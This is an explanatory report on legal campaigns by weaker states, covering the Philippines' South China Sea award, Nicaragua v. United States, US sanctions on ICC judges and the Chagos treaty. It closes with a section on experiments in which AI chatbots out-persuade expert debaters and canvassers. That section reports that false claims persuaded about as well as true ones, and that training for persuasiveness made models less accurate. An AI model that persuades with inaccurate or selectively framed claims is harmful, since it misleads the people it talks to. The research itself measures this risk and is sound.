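Benigno Aquino, who had brought the case, left office twelve days before the award. His successor, Rodrigo Duterte, wanted Chinese investment and played down the victory. Phan and Nguyen (2017) note that the Philippines first welcomed a "milestone decision" and later dismissed it as "a piece of paper". Radio Free Asia's *Lawyer Urges New Legal Case* reports a claim by a leading Chinese scholar of the dispute that the two governments had agreed in the second half of 2016 to shelve the award.

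Three years after the award, AMTI's *Failing or Incomplete* checked China's conduct against eleven of the tribunal's findings. It judged China to be in line with two and could not assess a third. Respect for the tribunal had little to do with even those two. China had stopped building islands in the Spratlys after running out of space for landfill. It had let Filipinos fish around the outside of Scarborough Shoal, though not in the lagoon, apparently as a favour to Duterte. He later said that in exchange he had agreed with President Xi Jinping to tolerate Chinese fishing in the Philippine zone.

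Duterte did not give up the award, though. In 2020 he told the UN General Assembly that it was "beyond compromise". In June 2022 his government ended more than three years of talks with China on joint oil and gas development because, his foreign secretary said, they had gone as far as the Philippine constitution allowed.

Ferdinand Marcos Jr., who took office that month, changed course. His coast guard took journalists to the confrontations and published its own videos. He also gave American forces access to four more bases. In November 2024 he signed the Maritime Zones Act, which wrote parts of the award into Philippine law.

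Clashes at sea have continued despite the ruling. ANI's *On tenth anniversary, China sprays invective over South China Sea ruling* lists several. In June 2024, Chinese coast guards boarded Philippine boats on a supply run to Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The following month, the two governments negotiated a provisional arrangement for supplying the marines there. In August 2025, a Chinese coast guard ship chasing a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal hit a Chinese destroyer. On 20 July 2026, eight days after the award's tenth anniversary, Chinese personnel at Second Thomas used wooden sticks to attack Filipinos in an inflatable boat.

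### Ten years on

AMTI has tracked how governments describe the ruling. The 2021 figures come from *34 nations back 2016 arbitral ruling*, a news report by Marquez on an earlier edition of AMTI's count.

| Date | States saying both parties must respect the ruling | States positive about it but not calling for compliance | States against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the award | 41 | | 31 publicly backing China's position |
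| 2021 | 8 | 34 | 8 |
| January 2025 | 27 | 17 | 8 |

Governments found it easier to promise before the ruling that they would respect it than to tell China afterwards to obey it. Because Duterte showed little interest in the ruling, they also had no reason to press China harder than the Philippines did. AMTI attributes the recovery in support after 2022 partly to Marcos's more active policy and partly to concern about international rules since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the two are hard to separate.

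On 12 July 2026 the Philippines, the United States, Britain and eleven other countries called the award final and legally binding, according to Associated Press' *14 nations and the EU reaffirm 2016 ruling invalidating China's claims*. The European Union said in its own statement that both parties must fully implement the award, according to GMA News' *PH, other countries reaffirm arbitral ruling invalidating China's claims*. If the EU spoke for all 27 of its members, then at least 37 states have backed the award, counting the joint statement's seven signatories from outside the EU and India, South Korea and Norway from AMTI's list. More than 170 states and other parties have ratified the convention, but the United States, which regularly urges China to comply, has not.

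Cabalza (2026) points out in *PH, allies affirm arbitral ruling in joint statement* that none of the ten other members of ASEAN signed the statement, although the Philippines was chairing the association that year. Vietnam was among those that didn't sign, even though it told the tribunal in 2014 that it had "no doubt" about the tribunal's jurisdiction and it shares the Philippine view of the nine-dash line. These countries gain from the award whether or not they endorse it, and endorsing it could damage their relations with China.

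Later that month the Philippines deposited a chart of Scarborough Shoal with the UN. According to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan affirms South China Sea sovereignty after Manila move* (2026), the chart showed a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles and a contiguous zone, where a state has limited policing powers, extending to 24 nautical miles. The size of the territorial sea fits the tribunal's finding that the shoal is a rock, but the tribunal did not decide which state owns it. China rejected the chart on 31 July. A Chinese expert in Global Times' *China firmly rejects Philippines' delimitation of so-called 'baselines of the territorial sea'* objected that a state must establish sovereignty before it draws baselines. This is a reasonable legal point, and it applies equally to the baselines China declared there in 2024.

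### Nicaragua and the United States

The United States had walked away from such a case before China did. In 1984 Nicaragua, with Reichler among its lawyers, sued the United States at the International Court of Justice for mining its harbours and arming the Contra rebels. After the court decided in November 1984 that it could hear the case, the United States withdrew from the proceedings and later ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. The court ruled against it in June 1986. The judges could not apply the UN Charter, because the United States had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties when it accepted the court's jurisdiction. They relied instead on customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow as binding, which forbids much the same conduct. The winner of a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment, but the United States vetoed the resolutions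 calling for compliance, and Congress approved another 100 million dollars for the Contras. Nicaragua then claimed compensation, which press reports put at 17 billion dollars. In 1990 its voters elected Violeta Chamorro, who needed American aid, and her government dropped the claim the following year.

### Sanctions on judges

A powerful state can also pressure the people who staff a court. The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. In 2020 the Trump administration sanctioned its prosecutor and another official over an investigation that included Americans in Afghanistan. President Biden lifted those sanctions in 2021. Trump authorised new ones in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. By the end of that year the sanctions covered eight judges, the prosecutor and his two deputies.

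American officials argue that the International Criminal Court (ICC) has no authority over citizens of countries that never joined it, such as the United States and Israel, and that both countries have their own courts. The ICC and its supporters reply that it has jurisdiction over crimes committed on its members' territory, much as France can try a foreigner for a murder in Paris. Afghanistan is a member, and the court has accepted Palestine as one, although the United States does not recognise Palestine as a state. The American position has also been inconsistent, since Biden called the court's 2023 warrant for Vladimir Putin justified even though Russia is not a member.

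The sanctions freeze any assets in the United States, bar entry and forbid Americans to do business with the people named. Their effects extend further because many payments and online services depend on American companies. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, told Le Monde in November 2025 that he had lost bank cards and accounts with firms such as Amazon. In December the court's appeals judges rejected an Israeli challenge to the investigation, and three days later the United States imposed sanctions on two judges from the majority. The warrants were still in force at the end of the year, which suggests the pressure had not changed decisions already made. It could still discourage lawyers from becoming ICC judges, or witnesses and banks from dealing with the court.

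The ICC has no police and depends on governments to make arrests. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte on one of its warrants, over killings in his campaign against drugs, and put him on a plane to The Hague. Marcos had refused to cooperate with the court but changed his mind after his alliance with the Duterte family collapsed.

### Title without possession

The 2016 arbitral tribunal had no police either, and AMTI considers international pressure the only way to enforce its award. In practice, control has depended on ships and garrisons. The tribunal refused to rule on the standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, which the Philippines still holds because its marines live on the *Sierra Madre*. The Philippines won on fishing at Scarborough Shoal, but it has no garrison there and China controls access. American warnings that the mutual defence treaty covers Philippine ships and aircraft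 probably restrain China more than the award does.

The award did reduce what the parties can plausibly dispute. For any government that accepts it, the contested waters around the Spratlys shrink from most of the southern South China Sea to scattered circles with a radius of 12 nautical miles. States can also use its reasoning without endorsing it, as Indonesia did in a 2020 note to the UN. The Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative found that by 2019 Chinese officials were mentioning the nine-dash line less often but had not given up the claim to historic rights. An official map in 2023 still showed the line.

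The Philippine legal scholar Lowell Bautista sees a longer-term benefit in the written record. In The Maritime Executive's *Scarborough Shoal and the Philippines' Paper Trail in the South China Sea*, he describes the chart, the Maritime Zones Act and years of diplomatic notes as "lawfare by accretion". A state's long silence about a rival's claim can become evidence for that claim, and regular protests prevent this. The Philippines has to keep protesting to retain this benefit, as Duterte's presidency showed, and it may matter only if China someday wants a settlement or another court hears a related case.

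Reed Bank, an undersea area west of the Philippine island of Palawan that probably holds natural gas, shows that a legal right does not guarantee practical use. The tribunal found that the Philippines alone has the right to exploit it. China continued to obstruct exploration there, and in April 2022 the Philippine government told the company with drilling rights to suspend work until security officials gave clearance.

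## A legal campaign that brought the stronger state to negotiate: Mauritius and the Chagos Islands

Mauritius, which has about 1.2 million people and no army, got further against Britain with a non-binding legal opinion than the Philippines did with its binding award, which China ignored. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognising Mauritian sovereignty over the Chagos Archipelago, a chain of more than sixty islands in the Indian Ocean. But Britain would not ratify it without American support, which President Trump withdrew in early 2026. In late November 2026 the treaty was still not in force, and the outcome remained open.

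### A dispute no court could hear

Britain governed the islands as a dependency of its colony of Mauritius until 1965, when it separated them so that the United States could build a military base on the largest, Diego Garcia. *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019), a summary by the International Court of Justice, describes how Britain got the colony's agreement. Mauritius's premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, wanted to lease the islands rather than give them up. Two British ministers concluded that if he refused, Britain would have to detach the islands by force. On 23 September he accepted in principle, in exchange for up to £3 million and a promise that the islands would return to Mauritius once the base was no longer needed. The next day Britain announced that it favoured independence for Mauritius, which followed in 1968.

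Between 1967 and 1973 Britain removed the remaining islanders, known as Chagossians, and barred those who had already left from returning. AP's *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* puts the number evicted at up to 2,000.

Mauritius has claimed the islands since at least 1980. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can settle a dispute between two states only if both accept its jurisdiction, and Britain's general acceptance excluded disputes with other members of the Commonwealth. When Mauritius talked in 2004 of leaving the Commonwealth in order to sue, Britain extended the exclusion to former members. Mauritius therefore tried both a tribunal whose authority Britain had accepted for some other subject and a procedure that did not require British consent.

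| Date | Forum | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Arbitral tribunal under the law of the sea convention | It has no power to decide whether Britain is the islands' "coastal State" | 3–2 |
| March 2015 | The same tribunal | Britain's marine reserve breached the convention | 5–0 |
| June 2017 | UN General Assembly | To ask the ICJ about the decolonisation of Mauritius | 94–15, with 65 abstentions |
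| February 2019 | ICJ | Britain must end its administration as rapidly as possible | 13–1 |
| May 2019 | UN General Assembly | Britain must withdraw within six months | 116–6, with 56 abstentions |
| January 2021 | Special chamber of the Law of the Sea tribunal | It can draw a sea boundary between Mauritius and the Maldives | 8–1 |

### The marine reserve

In April 2010 Britain declared a marine protected area around the islands and banned all fishing there. That gave Mauritius a claim it could take to compulsory arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Philippines later used the same procedure against China, and its chief lawyer, Paul Reichler, also acted for Mauritius.

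The convention gives the power to declare such zones to the "coastal State". Mauritius asked the tribunal to find that Britain was not the coastal State, and presented this as a question about the meaning of a term in the convention. The majority thought the question was really about who owned the islands. They held that an incidental connection with the law of the sea did not give them power over a dispute that was really about something else, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's press release, *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration (Mauritius v. United Kingdom)* (2015). The Philippines' case against China was then pending, and Klein (2015) connected the two cases within weeks in *Some lessons from Mauritius v UK for Philippines v China*.

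Mauritius did better with its complaint about the reserve itself. Britain argued that the reserve was a fisheries measure and therefore exempt from compulsory arbitration under the convention. The arbitrators rejected this argument because Britain had repeatedly defended the reserve in public as a way to protect coral and the wider environment. They then held unanimously that Britain's promises of 1965 were legally binding. The promises gave Mauritius rights to fish around the islands, to benefit from any oil or minerals, and to have the islands back when Britain no longer needed them for defence. Britain had repeated these promises so often since 1968 that it could no longer deny they were binding. The arbitrators found that Britain had breached the convention by declaring the reserve without proper regard for Mauritius's rights, and that it had consulted the United States far more fully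 than Mauritius.

A law journal article, *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration*, observes that few people in 1982, when states concluded the convention, would have predicted such a finding about a colonial promise. The finding had limited practical value, because Britain could still say it needed the islands for defence. The two dissenting judges, James Kateka and Rüdiger Wolfrum, went further than the majority. They thought that Britain had coerced the Mauritian ministers in 1965 and that the detachment violated the right of self-determination. Their opinion had no legal force, but it showed Mauritius that experienced judges might accept this argument in a forum that could consider it.

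### A question about decolonisation

The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on any legal question. No state has to consent, because the court answers the Assembly and not the parties to a dispute. Policy Exchange, a London think tank that opposes the Chagos treaty, points out that the Assembly made its request in 2017 at Mauritius's initiative, over the objections of Britain, the United States and Australia. Most members of the European Union abstained, a year after Britain had voted to leave it.

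The Assembly asked whether the decolonisation of Mauritius had been lawfully completed in 1968, given the separation of the islands, and what legal consequences followed from Britain's continued administration of them. Neither question mentioned sovereignty. This wording made the dispute about decolonisation, a subject over which the Assembly had long claimed authority. It had adopted its general declaration against colonialism in December 1960, five days before it recognised Algeria's right to independence.

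Britain objected that Mauritius was using the Assembly to get a ruling on a dispute between the two states that Britain had not agreed to take to court. The judges replied that the Assembly wanted guidance on its own work, and that differences of legal opinion between Britain and Mauritius did not make its request a lawsuit. They voted twelve to two to answer. Joan Donoghue, the American judge, wrote in dissent that the opinion in effect got round Britain's lack of consent. It is hard to see how the court could call British administration unlawful without, in practice, saying who should have the islands. But if a dispute between two states were enough to stop the court from answering, any colonial power could prevent the Assembly from getting legal advice about its colonies.

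The court reasoned that self-determination was already binding customary law when Britain separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965. The right belonged to the people of a colony's whole territory, so the colonial power could not keep part of it unless those people freely agreed. The court knew of no case since 1960 in which a UN body had accepted such a separation as lawful. The Mauritian ministers who agreed to it governed under British authority, and the judges did not regard their agreement as the free and genuine will of the people. The court therefore concluded that the decolonisation of Mauritius was incomplete and that Britain's administration of the islands was a continuing unlawful act. Peter Tomka, who had voted against giving an opinion, joined the majority on these points, so only Donoghue voted against them.

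In May 2019 the Assembly demanded that Britain leave the islands within six months. Only the United States, Australia, Hungary, Israel and the Maldives voted with Britain against the resolution. Britain let the deadline pass. It continued to exercise sovereignty in fact, as McNally (2024) notes in *The Metamorphosis of Soft Law in Mauritius/Maldives*.

### The case against the Maldives

Mauritius then started proceedings against the Maldives, which is its neighbour at sea if Mauritius owns the Chagos Islands. The two countries agreed to take the case to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), and Mauritius asked it to draw their maritime boundary. The Maldives objected that the chamber could not do so without first deciding a sovereignty dispute between Mauritius and Britain, which was not a party to the case. The objection therefore depended on whether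 that dispute still existed.

The Maldives argued that advisory opinions are not binding and could not be used to bind states "through the backdoor". In its judgment on these objections, *Delimitation Mauritius/Maldives* (2021), the ITLOS chamber agreed that the opinion was not binding but held that it was authoritative. States have no duty to comply with an advisory opinion as they would with a judgment against them, but the ICJ reaches its findings with the same rigour in both, so the chamber saw no reason to disregard them. It concluded that Mauritian sovereignty could be inferred from the opinion, and that if the ICJ had determined the matter, Britain's claim was "a mere assertion". The Assembly's six-month deadline was not binding either, but the chamber held that Britain's failure to meet it further weakened the British claim.

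According to the ITLOS press release *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary Between Mauritius and Maldives* (2021), the nine judges agreed that the case could go ahead without Britain. One of them, Bernard Oxman, dissented from the chamber's rejection of the objection about sovereignty. The two courts' reasoning is in some tension. The ICJ had justified answering the Assembly on the ground that it was not settling a territorial dispute, and two years later the chamber relied on that answer to treat the dispute as over. The chamber reasoned that decolonisation and sovereignty were inseparable in Mauritius's case.

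The judgment bound only Mauritius and the Maldives. Fietta's *ITLOS delimits maritime boundary in Mauritius v. Maldives* reports that when the chamber drew the boundary in 2023, it refused Mauritius's claim to seabed more than 200 nautical miles from its coasts. But other institutions had also started to treat the islands as Mauritian. In August 2021 the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, voted to stop recognising stamps issued by the British Indian Ocean Territory, Britain's name for its Chagos colony.

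### Why Britain agreed to negotiate

In November 2022 a Conservative government opened talks on sovereignty. It held eleven rounds before losing the 2024 election, and its Labour successor finished the treaty. In April 2026 the Labour minister Stephen Doughty told the House of Commons that the base had faced "no legal certainty for future operations" (Hansard, *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill*, 2026). The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said in September that the ICJ's ruling was only "advisory now", but that Mauritius could take further legal action and Britain should not run that risk.

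Mauritius's most plausible action would be another claim against Britain under the law of the sea convention. It failed in 2015 because sovereignty was in dispute, but it could now cite the chamber's ruling that the dispute was over. It is less clear how much damage such a case could do. The Commonwealth exclusion still keeps Mauritius from suing Britain at the ICJ. Britain, like China, has also opted out of compulsory proceedings on military activities under the convention, so a tribunal would struggle to order anyone off Diego Garcia. It might still rule on the surrounding waters, which could make other governments and companies reluctant to help supply the base.

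British ministers also had a reason to prefer a deal to a long fight, because Mauritius had repeatedly said that the base could stay. They could give up title to the islands, most of which Britain hardly used, and keep the base, which was what they cared about. Britain therefore had much less to lose by conceding than France, which had settlers in Algeria.

Diplomatic isolation may also have mattered. India and the African Union supported Mauritius, and Britain's standing at the UN was falling. In November 2017 Christopher Greenwood, the British judge on the ICJ, withdrew his bid for re-election, which left the court without one for the first time. He had been in the majority in the 2015 arbitration.

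The timing suggests that legal pressure, not just isolation, brought Britain to negotiate. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative MP, pointed out in the April debate that British and Mauritian officials had discussed sovereignty as early as January 2009, yet Britain still declared the marine reserve a year later. By 2022 Mauritius had an advisory opinion and a tribunal's ruling that gave the opinion effect. Britain held out for almost three years after the Assembly's deadline, but opened negotiations within two years of the ruling. This evidence is circumstantial, because the government has not published its legal advice and ministers defending an unpopular concession have good reason to stress the legal danger. Still, two governments from rival parties judged the legal risk the same way.

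### What the treaty provides

Britain and Mauritius signed the treaty on 22 May 2025. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) summarises its main terms. Mauritius is sovereign over the whole archipelago, including Diego Garcia, and the agreement lasts 99 years from its entry into force. Britain keeps the right to run the base with the United States and an option to extend the arrangement. Mauritius may resettle the other islands.

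Under the treaty, Britain would pay Mauritius £165 million a year for the first three years and £120 million in the fourth, according to Meakin-Durrant and Wingate's *Multimillion-pound payments to Mauritius on hold while London mulls Chagos deal*. Opponents in Britain say the treaty will cost about £35 billion, while the government says £3.4 billion. E-International Relations' *Will the Chagos Deal Survive?* (2026), an article that favours the treaty, explains that the larger figure is the sum of 99 years of payments, including future inflation, and the smaller one is their present value, which gives less weight to later payments.

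A simplified calculation comes close to the government's figure. If payments keep pace with inflation and the discount rate is 3.5 per cent a year, then the value today of £120 million a year for 99 years is:

£120m × (1 − 1.035⁻⁹⁹) ÷ 0.035 ≈ £3.3 billion

The higher payments in the first three years add another £0.1 billion. Both totals are therefore defensible, but only the smaller is comparable with Britain's defence spending this year.

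The choice of figure was part of a wider attempt to change the issue again. Conservatives called the treaty a "surrender" and asked voters to think of it as £35 billion that Britain could spend on its armed forces. They also warned that Mauritius was drawing closer to China. British voters had no say at the UN or in The Hague, but a British government needed their support.

### The Chagossians

Bertrice Pompe, a British citizen born on Diego Garcia, delayed the signing ceremony by obtaining an injunction in the early hours of 22 May, which a judge lifted later that day. TRT World's *'Completing decolonisation'* reports her criticism that the deal excluded Chagossians. Britain had expelled them from the islands, and the two governments neither included them in the negotiations nor gave them a vote on the result.

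In June 2025 four UN human rights experts urged both governments to suspend ratification and renegotiate, according to *British Indian Ocean Territory Deal*, a page by FOTBOT, a group that campaigns for Britain's overseas territories. The experts said the treaty did too little to protect Chagossians' rights, especially the right to return to Diego Garcia. The House of Lords later amended the implementing bill to require a referendum of Chagossians. The Commons removed the amendment, and ministers argued that a referendum could not reopen an agreement between two states.

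Chagossians disagree about the treaty. Olivier Bancoult, who began challenging the ban on return in the British courts in 1998, supports it. He won in 2000, but Britain imposed a new ban in 2004 and its highest court upheld that ban in 2008. His supporters see Mauritius as offering the only realistic prospect of resettlement. Others, many of them in Britain, want the islands to stay British or want Chagossians to choose for themselves. The treaty provides for a £40 million fund for Chagossians, but the fund does not address the objection about who should decide the islands' future.

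The legal argument that defeated Britain helps explain the Chagossians' exclusion. Mauritius won by showing that self-determination belonged to the people of the whole colony. On that view, Chagossians are part of the Mauritian people and have no separate right to decide what happens to the archipelago. The ICJ treated their resettlement as a human rights matter for the UN General Assembly to deal with later. If Mauritius had asked the islanders what they wanted, they might have given an answer it did not like.

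British opponents of the treaty have taken up the Chagossians' complaint. Priti Patel, then the Conservative foreign affairs spokeswoman, told the Commons in April 2026 that her party had "given them a voice", though a Conservative government had refused in November 2016 to let them resettle the islands, citing cost and security. Mauritius has also begun to say more about the Chagossians' role, and in October 2026 its acting president called for their meaningful participation, according to Anews' *Mauritius says Chagos sovereignty brings responsibilities toward Chagossians* (2026).

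### Waiting for Washington

The United States at first welcomed the treaty. Trump indicated his backing in February 2025, and in May his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said it secured the base for the long term. In January 2026, during a quarrel with European governments over his wish to acquire Greenland, Trump called the transfer "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". Relations worsened when Britain initially refused to let American bombers use Diego Garcia against Iran. In September he told the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that the treaty was a "terrible deal".

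American consent matters partly because of a 1966 agreement between Britain and the United States, under which the territory "shall remain under United Kingdom sovereignty". Opponents of the treaty argued that ratifying it would break this agreement. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) replies that they misread the agreement's intent and context. The British government nevertheless wanted to update the agreement before ratifying. Officials from both countries finished a text, but it was not politically approved because Trump changed his position. The implementing bill then ran out of time, and Doughty announced in April that it could not carry over into the next parliamentary session.

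The legal argument about 1966 may matter less than it seems, because Britain had decided not to proceed without Washington in any case. Reuters' *Britain has not paused Chagos Island deal ratification after US criticism* (2026) reports that a government spokesperson said so in February. By September Streeting was reviewing the treaty and had paused the payments to Mauritius.

allAfrica's *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* argues that Mauritius gave up its leverage by promising that the base could stay. It had already offered the Americans what they wanted and had nothing more to withhold. That may be too harsh, since Britain would probably never have offered sovereignty to a country that meant to close the base. But the promise did leave the last step to a government that no court had ruled against and that Mauritius had no means of pressing.

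Burnham met Mauritius's prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, in Antigua on 4 November 2026, and they agreed to work towards a shared plan by the end of the year. In ANI's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026), the Mauritian foreign minister, Dhananjay Ramful, said that without such a plan his government would have to choose "another course of action". Ramgoolam, whose father had accepted the detachment as premier, had reportedly warned Britain in October that this would mean going back to court. Another ruling could strengthen Mauritius's title, but it could not remove the roughly 2,500 mostly American personnel on Diego Garcia or make Parliament ratify the treaty.

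## Experiments that set AI persuasion against expert humans

Paul Reichler acted for Nicaragua, the Philippines and Mauritius, but nobody can rerun those cases with a weaker lawyer to measure how much his skill mattered. Persuasion experiments allow that comparison, because researchers randomly assign people to different persuaders and measure how well each one persuades them. In several experiments since 2025, AI models were more persuasive than skilled humans. The researchers fixed the question in advance, so the results bear only indirectly on reframing. The experiments also leave out rhetorical coercion, in which an opponent gives way without changing his mind.

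### Four studies of AI and human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their planned analyses before collecting the data. They published the results in June 2026 and added a follow-up survey in November. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, supported the work.

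In the first three studies, adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. Each then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A computer randomly matched them with an AI or a human, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political subject. The persuasive effect is how many points higher the persuaded group's final agreement was than the control group's, after adjusting for each person's first rating.

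The human persuaders included 132 ordinary Prolific users, 87 winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. For the second study, 43 debaters trained with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The third study used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

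The experts and canvassers had good reason to try hard. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and the researchers offered them cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, received the issues a week ahead and competed for prizes. Both groups were compared with commercial AI models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, which were instructed to persuade by providing information.

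### The size of the lead

In the first two studies, a conversation with an unrestricted AI raised agreement by 13.9 points. The table compares this effect with those of the debaters and of an AI that the researchers slowed down.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
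| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

The canvassers raised agreement by 6.9 points in their study, 5.9 points less than the AI did. The AI also beat the ordinary Prolific users and the tournament winners. The coached debaters came closest to it of the human groups. Among people who later took the follow-up survey, the AI's average lead over all human groups combined was 5.6 points.

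Skill made little difference among the humans. Within each group, the standard deviation of persuaders' effects was only about 0.7 points, so someone much better than average would have an effect only a point or two larger. No individual human did better than the AI's average. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

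The chat format did not suit the humans, however. The researchers prevented them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply, to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, while people usually speak at well over 100. A canvasser on a doorstep can also see the other person's face and hear their tone of voice. The studies therefore establish that AI persuades better than experts by text, but not whether it would do so in a courtroom or a parliament.

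### Voters and campaign advertisements

Political campaigns mostly rely on advertisements. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements, on immigration, the minimum wage and transgender rights. Two versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025 were about as persuasive as the videos.

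Newer models did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four of them in August 2025. A chatbot raised the share of Americans who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved 13.6 per cent of participants, compared with an estimated 5.9 per cent for a video. The second comparison is weaker, because the video failed to load and the researchers used a figure from their earlier work instead. The chatbots also wrote more, typically 614 words per conversation in the August experiment, up from 281 in the last of the earlier ones.

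Attitudes to candidates seem harder to shift than attitudes to policies, at least in the United States. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for candidates before elections in three countries. According to the American Enterprise Institute's article *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements that other researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points. Americans had probably already heard most of the arguments about Donald Trump, so a chatbot would have had less to tell them.

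### Claims per conversation

Since the unrestricted AI wrote five times as much per message as the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether volume explained its lead. They limited an AI's messages to the length and speed of the elite debaters'. Models do not reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers reset the target each day:

target for today = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. Suppose the debaters average 51 words and the AI has averaged 57 by the halfway point. The target for the second half is then (51 − 28.5) ÷ 0.5, or 45 words, which would bring the AI's overall average down to 51.

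Under these limits the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The people it talked to rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, by about 12 points on each scale. Their rating of how well it understood them fell by only about 7 points, and they thought it seemed more human.

The researchers then counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between AI and human persuaders.

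Inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a human or AI persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether participants thought the persuader had made things up.

The relationship flattens as the number of claims rises, because persuasion follows the logarithm of the number. If fewer claims caused the restricted AI's whole loss, a rough estimate of the gain from doubling them is:

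4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points

Going from 12 claims to 37 would therefore gain 4.2 points, but gaining another 4.2 would take about 114 claims in one conversation, which few people would read. If volume is the AI's main advantage, adding claims will soon stop helping, and further gains would have to come from choosing better ones.

It is less certain whether the claims themselves persuade people. The experiment did not assign a particular number of claims to each conversation, and the restricted AI was slower and briefer as well as less informative. Earlier evidence from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 models on 76,977 people, partly fills this gap. Its preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), explains that the researchers randomly assigned the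 models' persuasion instructions and compared the average number of claims each instruction produced with its effect on attitudes. Here too, instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive. Additional training for persuasiveness raised the effect by up to 51 per cent and better instructions by up to 27 per cent, but both made the models less accurate.

When Chen and colleagues gave models the same information-based instructions in their August 2025 experiment, the instructions made no clear difference overall, though they lowered GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7.

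*Just the Facts* (2026) examines the question with people who believed in conspiracy theories. When an AI tried to talk them out of their beliefs without evidence or reasoned argument, only 5.7 per cent of those who had leaned towards believing ended up leaning the other way, compared with 16.5 per cent in ordinary conversations. An AI limited to short replies used half as many words and made a third fewer claims, but did about as well as one without that limit. Volume could still matter, because by the estimate above, losing a third of the claims would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Both results fit the view that people need some evidence, but that each further piece adds less than the one before.

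David Rand, who worked on the 2025 studies of voters and of persuasion methods, points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Counting checkable claims does not measure such omissions. An advocate who picks which true facts to mention is choosing a frame, and the experiments did not measure how much of the AI's success came from that choice.

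### From agreement to action

A campaign needs people to vote, give money or put pressure on officials, and people who agree with it do not always do these things. In the fourth study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI made more people give and raised the average gift among those who gave.

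This was the AI's largest lead over professionals, but participants were giving away money they had just received from the researchers, and the canvassers were working by text. A direct debit, which street fundraisers usually want, is a much bigger commitment.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to enter a name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive updates. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

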